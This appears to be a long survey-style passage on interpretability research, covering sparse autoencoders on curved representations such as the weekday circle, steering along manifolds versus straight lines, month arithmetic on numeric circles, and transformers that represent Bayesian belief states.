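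Changing a single feature can also be misleading. Suppose two neighbouring features have directions 36 degrees apart, and a state lies exactly along the first. Adding an equal amount of the second feature turns the state only halfway towards the second direction and makes the vector 1.9 times as long. Moving the state along the circle requires turning the first feature down while turning the second up.

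The number of tiles may also depend on the size of the dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from a plain circle. Larger dictionaries cut the circle into finer pieces, and this kept lowering the training loss up to dozens of entries. In a simulation with one common curve and many rarer features, a dictionary of 100 million entries could use so many on the curve that it found only 3 million features. But when the points on the circle also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped adding tiles early. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is typical of real models.

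In Haiku, three dictionaries of different sizes learned count features with very similar ranges. This is evidence against endless tiling here and suggests that the ten features are not just arbitrary divisions of the curve. The similarity could still partly come from the dictionaries' shared training method. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds? (2026)* also addresses the wider question of how autoencoders handle curved structure.

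### Place cells on a line of text

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Different place cells cover different stretches of a straight track, as the count features cover different parts of a line. The features for the number of characters remaining resemble boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall. The count features also cover wider ranges at higher counts, much as number perception in biology gets coarser as the numbers grow.

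The researchers say that the analogies aren't perfect. One important difference is that a place cell is a physical neuron, and an electrode can record its firing field without any dictionary. The count features are directions found by training a dictionary to reconstruct the model's activity sparsely, and the circle experiments show that such training can produce overlapping fields from a continuous curve. The fields in Haiku's dictionary therefore don't show that the model itself divides the line into places. Stronger evidence would be individual units inside the model with the same fields, or later computations that treat the ten directions differently from the points between them.

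## Sparse autoencoders and steering on curved representations

Researchers had found curved representations in language models before the character count. The best-known is a circle for the days of the week, which has become the standard test case for what a sparse autoencoder does to a curved representation and whether steering should follow the curve. The latest experiments suggest that this circle is less continuous than it looks.

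### The circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one direction. They counted a feature as genuinely two-dimensional if no change of axes would split it into parts that vary independently or into alternatives that never occur together. A circle passes this test because its two coordinates constrain each other and are usually both nonzero.

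Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for the search. An autoencoder can rebuild any point in a plane from two directions, but usually both would have to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many directions in the same plane, each close to its neighbours. Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, they found one for days, one for months and one for years of the twentieth century, each forming a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

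"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tested whether models use their circular representations of weekdays by giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts like "Two days from Monday is". It replaced the activation at "Monday" with one that had another day's position on the circle and average values everywhere else. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation, so the plane of the circle seems to hold nearly everything the models use to identify the day. GPT-2 also had the circle but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, so having the circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.

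Engels and colleagues noted that the days of the week formed seven clumps with nothing between them. But they also found that the representation of "very late on Monday" fell slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

### How an autoencoder divides a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied more generally what autoencoders do with curves in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They distinguish three outcomes. In *compact capture*, a small fixed group of entries spans the subspace that contains the curve, and the same entries are active at every point. For a circle, two entries are enough:

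$$x = b + (1+\cos\theta)\,d_1 + (1+\sin\theta)\,d_2, \qquad b = -d_1-d_2$$

The bias $b$ is there because an entry's strength can't be negative. But the bias is the same for every token, so on tokens that have nothing to do with weekdays, both entries would have to stay at strength 1 to cancel it.

In *shattering* (unrelated to the shattering dimensionality of the prefrontal recordings), each entry is active only on its own stretch of the curve. The days of the week might take seven entries, with one active at a time. In *dilution*, many entries overlap. Entries for "Tuesday", "midweek" and "not the weekend" might all be active on the same token, and no small group of them can reconstruct the whole circle.

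Bhalla and colleagues first trained autoencoders on artificial data. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips, at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. The dictionaries had 512 entries, and the researchers varied the limit on how many could be active at once from 3 to 25. With the tightest limits, the autoencoders shattered the shapes, unsurprisingly, since three entries can't provide even one for each of four shapes. Compact capture worked best at an intermediate limit. With looser limits, the autoencoders diluted each shape across redundant entries.

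They then trained five autoencoder designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined nine concepts, including temperature, age, colour and weekdays. The reconstruction of each curve kept improving as they added entries, even when there were many more entries than the flat dimensions the curve occupies, so these autoencoders had diluted the curves. Among the entries for calendar years, some were active once a decade, for years ending in a particular digit, while others covered a whole decade. For temperature, one entry at the cold end was labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and one at the hot end was about extreme heat, according to *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of this work.

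Different autoencoders learned quite different dictionary entries, but the combined strengths of those entries gave very similar coordinates along any one curve. Dictionaries trained on the same model often disagree, perhaps partly because they divide the same curves in different places.

### Finding the entries that belong together

Researchers who want to recover a curve from a dictionary without knowing the concept in advance have to work out which entries belong to it. Similarity of direction is an unreliable guide. On an evenly spaced circle of seven days, the directions for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, but for days three apart it is −0.90. Engels and colleagues could still find the circle because each day's direction was similar enough to the next day's to form a chain.

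Bhalla and colleagues used joint activity instead. They set $s_i$ to +1 when entry $i$ was active and −1 when it wasn't, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big)$$

$h_i$ accounts for how often entry $i$ is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures how entries $i$ and $j$ are related after accounting for all the others. If $J_{ij}$ is positive, the two are active together more often than expected, as in compact capture, and if it is negative, they tend to exclude each other, as in shattering.

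If two entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are active on the same token less often than chance predicts, that is evidence that they belong to the same curve. Two unrelated entries that are each active on 1% of tokens should coincide on about one token in 10,000. If the autoencoder has split a curve for the days of the week into a separate entry for each day, the entries for Tuesday and Friday would never coincide, because a token can't name both days.

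The researchers grouped entries with strong couplings of either sign, then checked that each group's activity lay mostly in a few dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one they hadn't known about, which tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text.

In a comparison that covered three known concepts and only nine entries, couplings separated the right entries much more cleanly than similarity of direction did. Dilution makes the groups harder to find because it produces both positive and negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues therefore describe the method as a workaround until there are tools that look for curves directly.

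### Labels that miss the shared variable

A reader who looks at entries one at a time can miss an arrangement like the one described in Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*. An automatic search found a set of states ordered by how well a word rhymes with "-ore", from perfect rhymes like "door" through near-rhymes like "car" to poor rhymes like "wire".

Goodfire lists 23 autoencoder entries that reconstruct this arrangement, along with their automatic labels. One label describes words beginning with "Hor", another describes words beginning with "morph", and others describe human evolutionary history and the boundaries between HTML tags. Most of the labels involve the letters "or", so a careful reader might guess that the group relates to spelling, but none of the labels mentions rhyme. The arrangement alone also doesn't show that the model uses it to write rhymes.

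Entries can also get plausible labels when the network has learned nothing. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting entries scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as entries from trained transformers, probably because even a random network passes on information about its input. An entry that is active on one particular word will get a sensible label whether or not the network has learned anything about that word.

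This is a serious objection to using labels as evidence, but it is weaker against the weekday circle. A network with random weights assigns unrelated vectors to the seven days, so it would put Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday only by chance. The calendar order must come from training. When Engels and colleagues changed a state's position on the circle, the model's answers changed to match, which wouldn't happen in an untrained network.

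### Steering around the circle and across it

Suppose a model represents the months on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0) and July at (−1, 0). The usual way to steer from January to July is to add an increasing multiple of the difference between them, which gives the path $(1-2t,\ 0)$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Halfway along, the state is at (0, 0), which is equally far from all twelve months and represents none of them. The path $(\cos \pi t,\ \sin \pi t)$ instead follows the circle through February, March and the other months in between.

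If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, Monday and Thursday are nearly opposite each other. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are. Seen from the centre, just 29% of the line lies closer in direction to Tuesday or Wednesday than to Monday or Thursday, and that part is never more than 36% as far out as the days. If the geometry matters, steering along this line should make the model jump from Monday to Thursday.

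In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the last token's activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve, the behaviour manifold, to the probabilities the model normally gives the possible answers.

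They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps. At each step, they compared the model's output probabilities $p$ with the nearest point $q$ on the behaviour manifold, using

$$d = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they overlap less. The totals over the whole path were much lower when steering followed the curve:

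| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability moved steadily from each answer to the next when steering followed the curve, but jumped between answers that aren't neighbours when steering followed the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

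A reverse test started with a chosen path along the behaviour manifold and used a computer to search for activations that would produce it, without using the curve fitted to the activations. The paths it found followed that curve fairly well for days, months and letters, with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The match was weaker for ages (0.47 versus 0.24). The score doesn't count deviations in directions that the fitted curve doesn't use, so the agreement is only partial.

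Similar results held for surfaces and images. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama long random walks through a grid of arbitrary words. Llama learned from these walks which words were neighbours. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface moved its predictions sideways across the grid, but not up or down. They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along a curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous frames and then a jump.

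In the car experiment, distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the behaviour manifold. The researchers calculated the "behaviour" from distances between activations, so this correlation is less impressive than it sounds, and the video frames are better evidence.

The comparison in the table is also flawed because steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components of the prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the entire activation with an average. Some of straight-line steering's odd output could come from losing other information about the prompt. A straight path within the same 64 components would have been a fairer baseline.

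The curve also passes through the average state for every intermediate answer, but so would a zigzag of straight lines from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. The results are therefore good evidence that the order of the states matters, but weaker evidence that the space between them is meaningful.

### When a straight line is good enough

Straight-line steering often works, as the swap of Texas features for California features did, and Goodfire itself describes linear methods as "surprisingly powerful".

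Curved geometry is compatible with this success. Some concepts may lie along straight lines. Even on the weekday circle, the midpoint between two neighbouring days is 90% of the radius from the centre, so a short straight step stays close to the curve. And if someone only wants the model to output "Thursday", the intermediate activations matter much less than the final one. Following the curve should help most when intermediate values matter, for example when making a description of the weather slightly warmer.

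Wurgaft and colleagues tested concepts whose values are also the model's answers, which makes a curve in behaviour easy to define. They leave open whether more abstract behaviour, such as refusing requests or flattering users, has a curve that would be useful for steering to follow.

### Seven states or a continuous ring

Researchers fit the weekday curve through seven averages, so the fitting method determines the states between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether those in-between states have any meaning in a model. They built the curve the same way, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, but steered at layer 2 instead of layer 28.

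The output changed little near each day and then quickly on the way to the next, whereas equal steps around a continuous circle should have roughly equal effects. The transitions at layer 28 may therefore be smooth because that layer is close to the output, leaving few later layers to turn a mixture of two days back into one of them.

The researchers also calculated how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 would affect the activation at layer 28. This sensitivity had seven low points, one at each day, and the low regions extended outwards from the ring like spokes. Much of the pattern in the output came from the words for the days, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those words.

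The earlier evidence for continuous time also looks weaker now. In prompts like "It was {time} on {day}", changing the clock time shifted the state by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving a state halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted time by little more than a minute, whereas an equally large push outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. Llama does represent the time of day, but apparently not as positions between days on the circle.

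Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps represent uncertainty, using prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The state mostly stayed near one day's spoke and moved inwards as the prompt became less certain. It was 21% to 27% closer to the centre when both days were equally likely than when one day was certain. The inside of the circle therefore has some meaning, even though the centre represents no particular day.

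A list of features describes this arrangement surprisingly well. The list would have seven directions, one for each day of the week, and the amount along each would be something like confidence in that day. As with the character count, the names and amounts alone would leave out the order of the days.

The results were similar on ordinary web text. States for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from contexts that shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shared shift left seven clusters.

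Weekdays are discrete, so colour or temperature might behave differently. The character count has more actual values along its curve. The interpretation of the spokes also relies on earlier findings that natural states tend to have low sensitivity, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. Still, the weekday experiments show that a smooth curve through a few averages isn't evidence of a continuous variable.

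### Adding months without turning the circle

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B calculates the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. If the model instead started at August and turned halfway around the circle of months, the circle would explain the computation as well as how the model stores the month.

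They located the addition by copying parts of the activation from one prompt to another. At the last token, they could change the starting month and the number of months separately until the MLP in layer 18. After that MLP, changing either input separately worked much less well, but they could still change the answer itself. They couldn't reliably detect a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25, so the model had combined the two inputs before any such circle appeared.

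Copying the relevant part of the model's state from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to make it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across month questions, this second kind of copying produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month. The model also kept the sums 3 and 15 separate, although both correspond to March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

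The sum does lie on circles, but they are circles for ordinary numbers. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ is at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

and the periods include 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through the example 6 + 8 on several circles. With period 2, both numbers are at 0, and so is the sum. With period 5, they are at 1 and 3, and the sum is at 4. With period 10, they are at 6 and 8, and the sum is again at 4, because 14 is one full turn plus 4. Together, these positions help to identify 14.

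Adding positions on a circle means adding angles, which requires products of the two inputs:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

A weighted sum of the separate coordinates can't compute these products, for the same reason it couldn't solve the exclusive-or problem. But each neuron in this MLP multiplies two readings of its input. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that do most of the addition. In about 17 of them, one reading responds mostly to the starting month, day or hour, and the other to the number being added.

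The 28 neurons form one cluster for each period, and the neurons in a cluster together represent the correct position on that period's circle. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Removing just the two neurons that distinguish odd from even made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer.

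Geometry therefore explains part of this computation. The circle of months, which was the easiest geometry to see, identifies the starting month, so changing it changes the answer, but the addition happens on other circles. Without the copying experiments, rotation around the circle of months would have been a very plausible but incorrect explanation. The correct explanation also depends on individual neurons with identifiable roles, so it combines the Hopfieldian and Sherringtonian approaches.

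Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they didn't trace how the model turns 14 into February. To steer the sum directly, they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which is why Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". Todd and colleagues cite earlier findings that interventions can have illusory effects or push a model outside its natural range of activity. The copying experiments are more convincing than those with enlarged circles because the copied values came from the model's own activity.

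### How flexible a map should be

The copying experiments follow an approach called *causal abstraction*. A researcher proposes an algorithm, maps its variables to parts of the network's state, and checks that changing a part of the state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. The maps are usually linear, so each variable corresponds to a subspace. Curved representations seem to require more flexible maps, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm, so flexibility can make the method meaningless.

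If every question about months produces a slightly different state, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table, assigning each state whatever value an algorithm needs. It could assign 14 to the state for "six months after August" if the proposed algorithm is addition, or half a turn if it is rotation. Both algorithms would appear to fit because the map itself would supply the values. Linear maps are much less flexible, but they can miss variables that the network doesn't store linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how complex a map should be without an assumption about how networks store information.

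Wurgaft and colleagues suggest fitting curves to naturally occurring activations. Their fit doesn't use the results of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust the curve to produce the behaviour they wanted. But the activations constrain the curve only at the points where there are data. Seven averages fix only seven points on the weekday curve, and the experiments of Gupta and colleagues give little reason to think that the points between them represent anything.

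The addition result is less vulnerable to this problem. Feucht and colleagues used linear subspaces with at most 16 dimensions. They also steered answers about months, weekdays and hours with linear probes trained on ordinary addition. A map that had only memorised the addition problems would not be expected to work on those questions.

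## Transformers that update a belief with each token

Researchers found the weekday circle by fitting a curve to seven averages and then interpreting it. With transformers trained on artificial sequences, researchers can work out what to look for before they look inside the network. They design the process that generates the tokens, so they can use probability theory to calculate the state an ideal predictor would be in after each token. The trajectory here runs across tokens rather than layers.

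### Guessing a hidden state

A *hidden Markov process* is in one of several states that nobody can observe. At each step it emits a token, with probabilities that depend on its state, and then stays in that state or moves to another. Someone who sees only the tokens can keep a *belief*, which is a probability for each state, and update it with Bayes' rule.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9. It emits "1" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise emits "0". An observer who starts with an even belief and sees "1" should now give A a probability of

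$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3} = 0.727$$

The process may then switch, so the probability that it will be in A at the next step is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682.

A second "1" raises the belief to 0.781. The first "1" added 0.182 and the second only 0.099, so a token's effect depends on the belief before it. Over a long run of 1s, the belief levels off at about 0.85, which is a fixed point for that input.

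The same rule works for any number of states. If the row vector $\eta$ is the current belief, and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting token $x$ and moving from each state to each other state, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.08\\0.03&0.27\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The matrix on the right is the one for "1" in the example.

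If the hidden state never changed, the observer would only need a running total. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that the logarithm of a hypothesis's probability would then be a sum of contributions from the tokens, plus a term that all hypotheses share. Each "1" would add log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98, to the log odds of A, much as each word of a review added to the sentiment network's total. A running total is not enough when the state can switch, because the possibility of a switch shrinks the log odds after the first "1" from 0.98 to 0.76 and shrinks more confident beliefs by a larger fraction.

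### A fractal predicted in advance

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the hidden state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps all the beliefs in the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of it. Sequences of two tokens give nine even smaller copies, sequences of three give 27, and so on, so the beliefs an ideal observer could reach form a fractal.

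To look for this fractal in the network, the researchers used ordinary linear regression to map the 64-dimensional residual stream to the ideal beliefs. The mapped activations closely reproduced the predicted pattern. Since a regression on 64 dimensions might fit points to almost any shape, they ran several controls. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, keeping the same fractal as the target, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

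Another process emits two random bits, then their exclusive-or, and repeats. The first bit of each triplet doesn't help an observer predict the second, but the observer must remember the first to predict the third. Beliefs can therefore differ even when they give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's states matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The whole geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

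Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that does the exclusive-or task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't require the linear format, though training tends to produce it. They also say they hadn't tested whether the network contained a circuit for Bayesian updating.

Later work added a control that weakens some results of this kind. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states. Linear maps recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.78 to 0.93, but they did about as well on untrained transformers, and a map from just the last four tokens did as well or better. As with the autoencoders trained on random transformers, information about the input may be enough to produce the result. The evidence for the Mess3 fractal is stronger because the fractal was missing early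 in training, but the fit alone wouldn't have shown that the network had learned it.

### How attention approximates the update

Bayesian updating computes each belief from the one before, but an attention layer processes all positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 updates beliefs under this constraint.

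They found two fractals. The one after the MLP was the predicted one, but the one after attention had a different shape. It matched a simpler calculation, in which each token makes its own correction to the starting belief, as if the others didn't exist:

$$\Pr(S) + \sum_{s}\big[\Pr(S\mid z_s) - \Pr(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the current hidden state and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. In Mess3, the correction from a token $n$ positions back shrinks as $(1-3x)^n$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. For $x = 0.15$, each additional position back multiplies the correction by 0.55. The network's attention weights decayed at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The vectors that attention added for the three tokens pointed towards the three corners of the triangle.

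In the two-state example, a correction shrinks to 80% with every step. Adding the separate corrections works for a single "1", but increasingly overshoots after that:

| Number of 1s seen | Sum of separate corrections | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| 2 | 0.827 | 0.781 |
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.824 |
| 4 | 1.037 | 0.841 |

The last sum can't be a probability. These values need correcting, and in the trained network the MLP did this at each position separately. Piotrowski and colleagues describe its effect as a smooth warping but don't have an exact account of it.

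The theory also predicted when one attention head wouldn't be enough. If $x$ is greater than 1/3, then $1-3x$ is negative, and a token's influence should change sign with each further step. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce these alternating signs. In this case, transformers with one head represented the beliefs incompletely, and adding a second head that acted in the opposite direction fixed the problem. This successful prediction is better evidence for the mechanism than another visual match between theory and model would be. The theory fits best when tokens are moderately informative about the hidden state, and the deviations grow outside that range.

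In this one-layer network, attention computes each position's belief from the token embeddings, not from the previous belief. The finished belief appears only after the MLP, where no later position can read it, so changing the belief at the fifth token would leave the belief at the sixth unchanged. The sequence of beliefs can therefore follow Bayes' rule exactly without each belief causing the next. A push along a line attractor, by contrast, persists because the network's next state depends on its current one. Deeper transformers can pass partly computed beliefs to later positions, so the one-layer result doesn't hold for them in general.

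The approximation can be extremely good. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports on a transformer with 2.68 million parameters, trained on 20-token sequences from another hidden Markov process. The uncertainty in its predictions differed from the exact answer by 0.000075 bits on average. It also stayed close to the exact answer on sequences up to two and a half times as long as those in training, so it probably wasn't relying on a memorised table of training sequences.

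### Several beliefs at once

Text must depend on far more hidden states than a residual stream has dimensions. If the source has independent parts, a network can use fewer dimensions by tracking each part separately. For example, two independent two-state processes have four joint states, and a belief over four states normally takes three dimensions. Because the processes are independent, the joint probabilities are products of the separate ones, so two dimensions are enough.

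Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five such processes side by side and turned each combination of their outputs into one of 432 tokens. The token numbers did not reveal the five parts. A joint belief would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs with two dimensions each would need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the network's activations, and each process had its own plane, nearly at right angles to the others. Networks large enough to represent the whole joint belief gave similar results.

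The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks' activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions, and the networks made better predictions. Training therefore seems to favour separate parts even when they are only an approximation, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to study a large model one subspace at a time.

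### Estimating a distribution from a list of numbers

A language model can also infer something about the process that generated its prompt, although nobody designed its training data to test this. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the distribution.

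The researchers collected activations for means from 300 to 700 with the spread held at 100, and for spreads from 20 to 200 with the mean held at 500. Each set formed a smooth, clearly curved line, and the two lines were roughly at right angles. Adding them didn't reproduce the surface formed by all combinations of mean and spread, so how the model represents the mean depends on the spread. Separate sets of features for the mean and the spread would miss this interaction.

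To see how the belief changes, Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then numbers with a mean of 700. The mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly. A model that averaged all the numbers it had seen would have needed another 1,000 to reach even 500, so this one must discount old evidence. The spread of its predictions increased after the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The state therefore moved from one region to another through states with a much wider spread, rather than along the curve of means from 300 to 700.

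Sarfati and colleagues call the two regions attractors and interpret the wide spread of predictions as uncertainty about the source. Both readings are plausible, but nobody perturbed the state to test whether it would return to those regions. A wide spread could mean that the model is unsure of the mean or that it is confident the source itself is highly variable.

The probes were accurate but gave a misleading impression of the geometry. A set of probes, one for each of nine means, identified the right mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less useful for means further from that range, and no single direction worked as a scale for the whole curve.

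The steering results were consistent with this. When the researchers moved last-layer states in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the predictions became far too spread out along the way, whereas following the curve kept the spread close to 100. Averaging does not necessarily widen the predictions. If the model's scores for each number followed the logarithm of a normal distribution exactly, averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 would give a normal distribution centred on 500 with the original spread. A third method, which followed the directions of the probes, preserved the spread only between about 300 and 500. The researchers limit their conclusions to numerical settings, because most of what a model might infer from ordinary text is harder to place on a continuous scale.

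### Autoencoders that treat each token separately

Beliefs carry information from one token to the next, but a standard sparse autoencoder treats each token separately. Its training loss adds up the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty at each token, and no term connects an entry's strength at one token to its strength at the next. In Bayesian terms, this is a prior under which strengths at different tokens are independent and the typical number of active entries is the same at the start of a text as at the end. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that these assumptions are false for language.

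Measurements on two language models contradicted both assumptions. The intrinsic dimension of the activations rose steadily with position in the text, and the activations of the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation.

An autoencoder can still find persistent features when its loss contains a false assumption. If the activations at ten successive tokens all contain "this is a legal document", the same entry can be active on all ten. But the penalty doesn't favor that solution over one that uses different entries from token to token, so how much this matters is an empirical question.

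Lubana and colleagues' alternative, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer builds the predictable part from earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse code describes the novel part. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations about as well as standard autoencoders did.

The predictable part captured structure that changes more slowly. In 50 synthetic stories, its codes were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events, which wasn't generally true of the standard codes. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable codes grouped the words by the correct reading and the standard codes grouped them by the misleading one. In conversations, the predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's and traced a smooth path, while the standard codes traced a jagged one.

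The smooth paths are the weakest of these results because the method builds the predictable part as a weighted average of earlier codes, and averages change slowly whatever the text is about. In a more informative test, the researchers gave the model a random walk through a small network of words, then replaced the predictable code for the current word with the code for another. The model's predictions changed to fit the new location for only four of the nine words, but none of the other codes allowed such an edit. The researchers leave systematic causal tests to future work. Training was unstable in some Llama models until they changed the sparsity method, and it worked less well in late layers.

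The new method still assumes that the novel parts are independent over time, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. It is wrong in the two-state example, where the predictable part is the belief before the token and the novel part is the change in belief. A "1" adds 0.182 to a belief of 0.5 but only 0.099 to a belief of 0.682, so the novel part depends on the predictable one.

### Reading a belief and predicting its next move

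A defender of features could reply that all this already fits their account. If a linear map recovers the belief, then "the process is in state A" has a direction, and the activation's position along it gives the probability. That is a feature by the usual definition. Three such features describe every belief in the Mess3 fractal, and the near-perpendicular planes that Shai and colleagues found in 2026 look like what someone searching for features would hope to find.

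The reply is right about the toy networks' states, but a sparse autoencoder may not recover those features. An uncertain belief would keep several of them active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Shai and colleagues suggest this could explain why some autoencoder entries are active on a large share of tokens.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) tried to recover beliefs from groups of dictionary entries. In a small transformer trained on five combined processes, the method found a separate group for each process, with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma 2 9B, where nobody knows the hidden states, it found 13 groups that seemed to form triangles or tetrahedra. Entries can cover such a shape without representing a mixture of its corners, so Levinson tested whether a token's position in the shape predicted the model's output better than the best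 single entry did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of the three random groups did. Steering mostly failed to distinguish real groups from random ones. The best candidate seems to separate first-, second- and third-person text, but Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

Even a perfect list of the beliefs a network represents would omit the rule for updating them. Suppose another process emits tokens exactly as the two-state example does, but stays in its state with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9. Networks trained on the two processes could represent an even belief between the two states by the same feature at the same strength. After a "1", the belief should be 0.682 in the network trained on the original process and 0.545 in the other. A researcher could tell the networks apart only by watching how the belief changes, or by examining the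 weights, as Piotrowski and colleagues did.

Abdullah X tested for such a rule directly by sorting each network's activations into four clusters and counting how often one cluster followed another. When tokens gave clear information about the hidden state, these frequencies came close to the true transition probabilities, but they were almost as close in an untrained network. With moderately informative tokens, training made a clear difference. Swapping in an activation from a different cluster also changed the output much more than swapping in one from the same cluster. Clustering a sparse autoencoder's codes instead of the activations didn't improve the frequencies in any condition.

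With the least informative tokens, the counts were no better than chance. The four clusters are a crude summary of a continuous belief, so this result doesn't mean the network had no rule. The network still predicted tokens almost as well as an exact Bayesian observer, and a linear map recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.78.

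## Reading a transformer's layers as a trajectory

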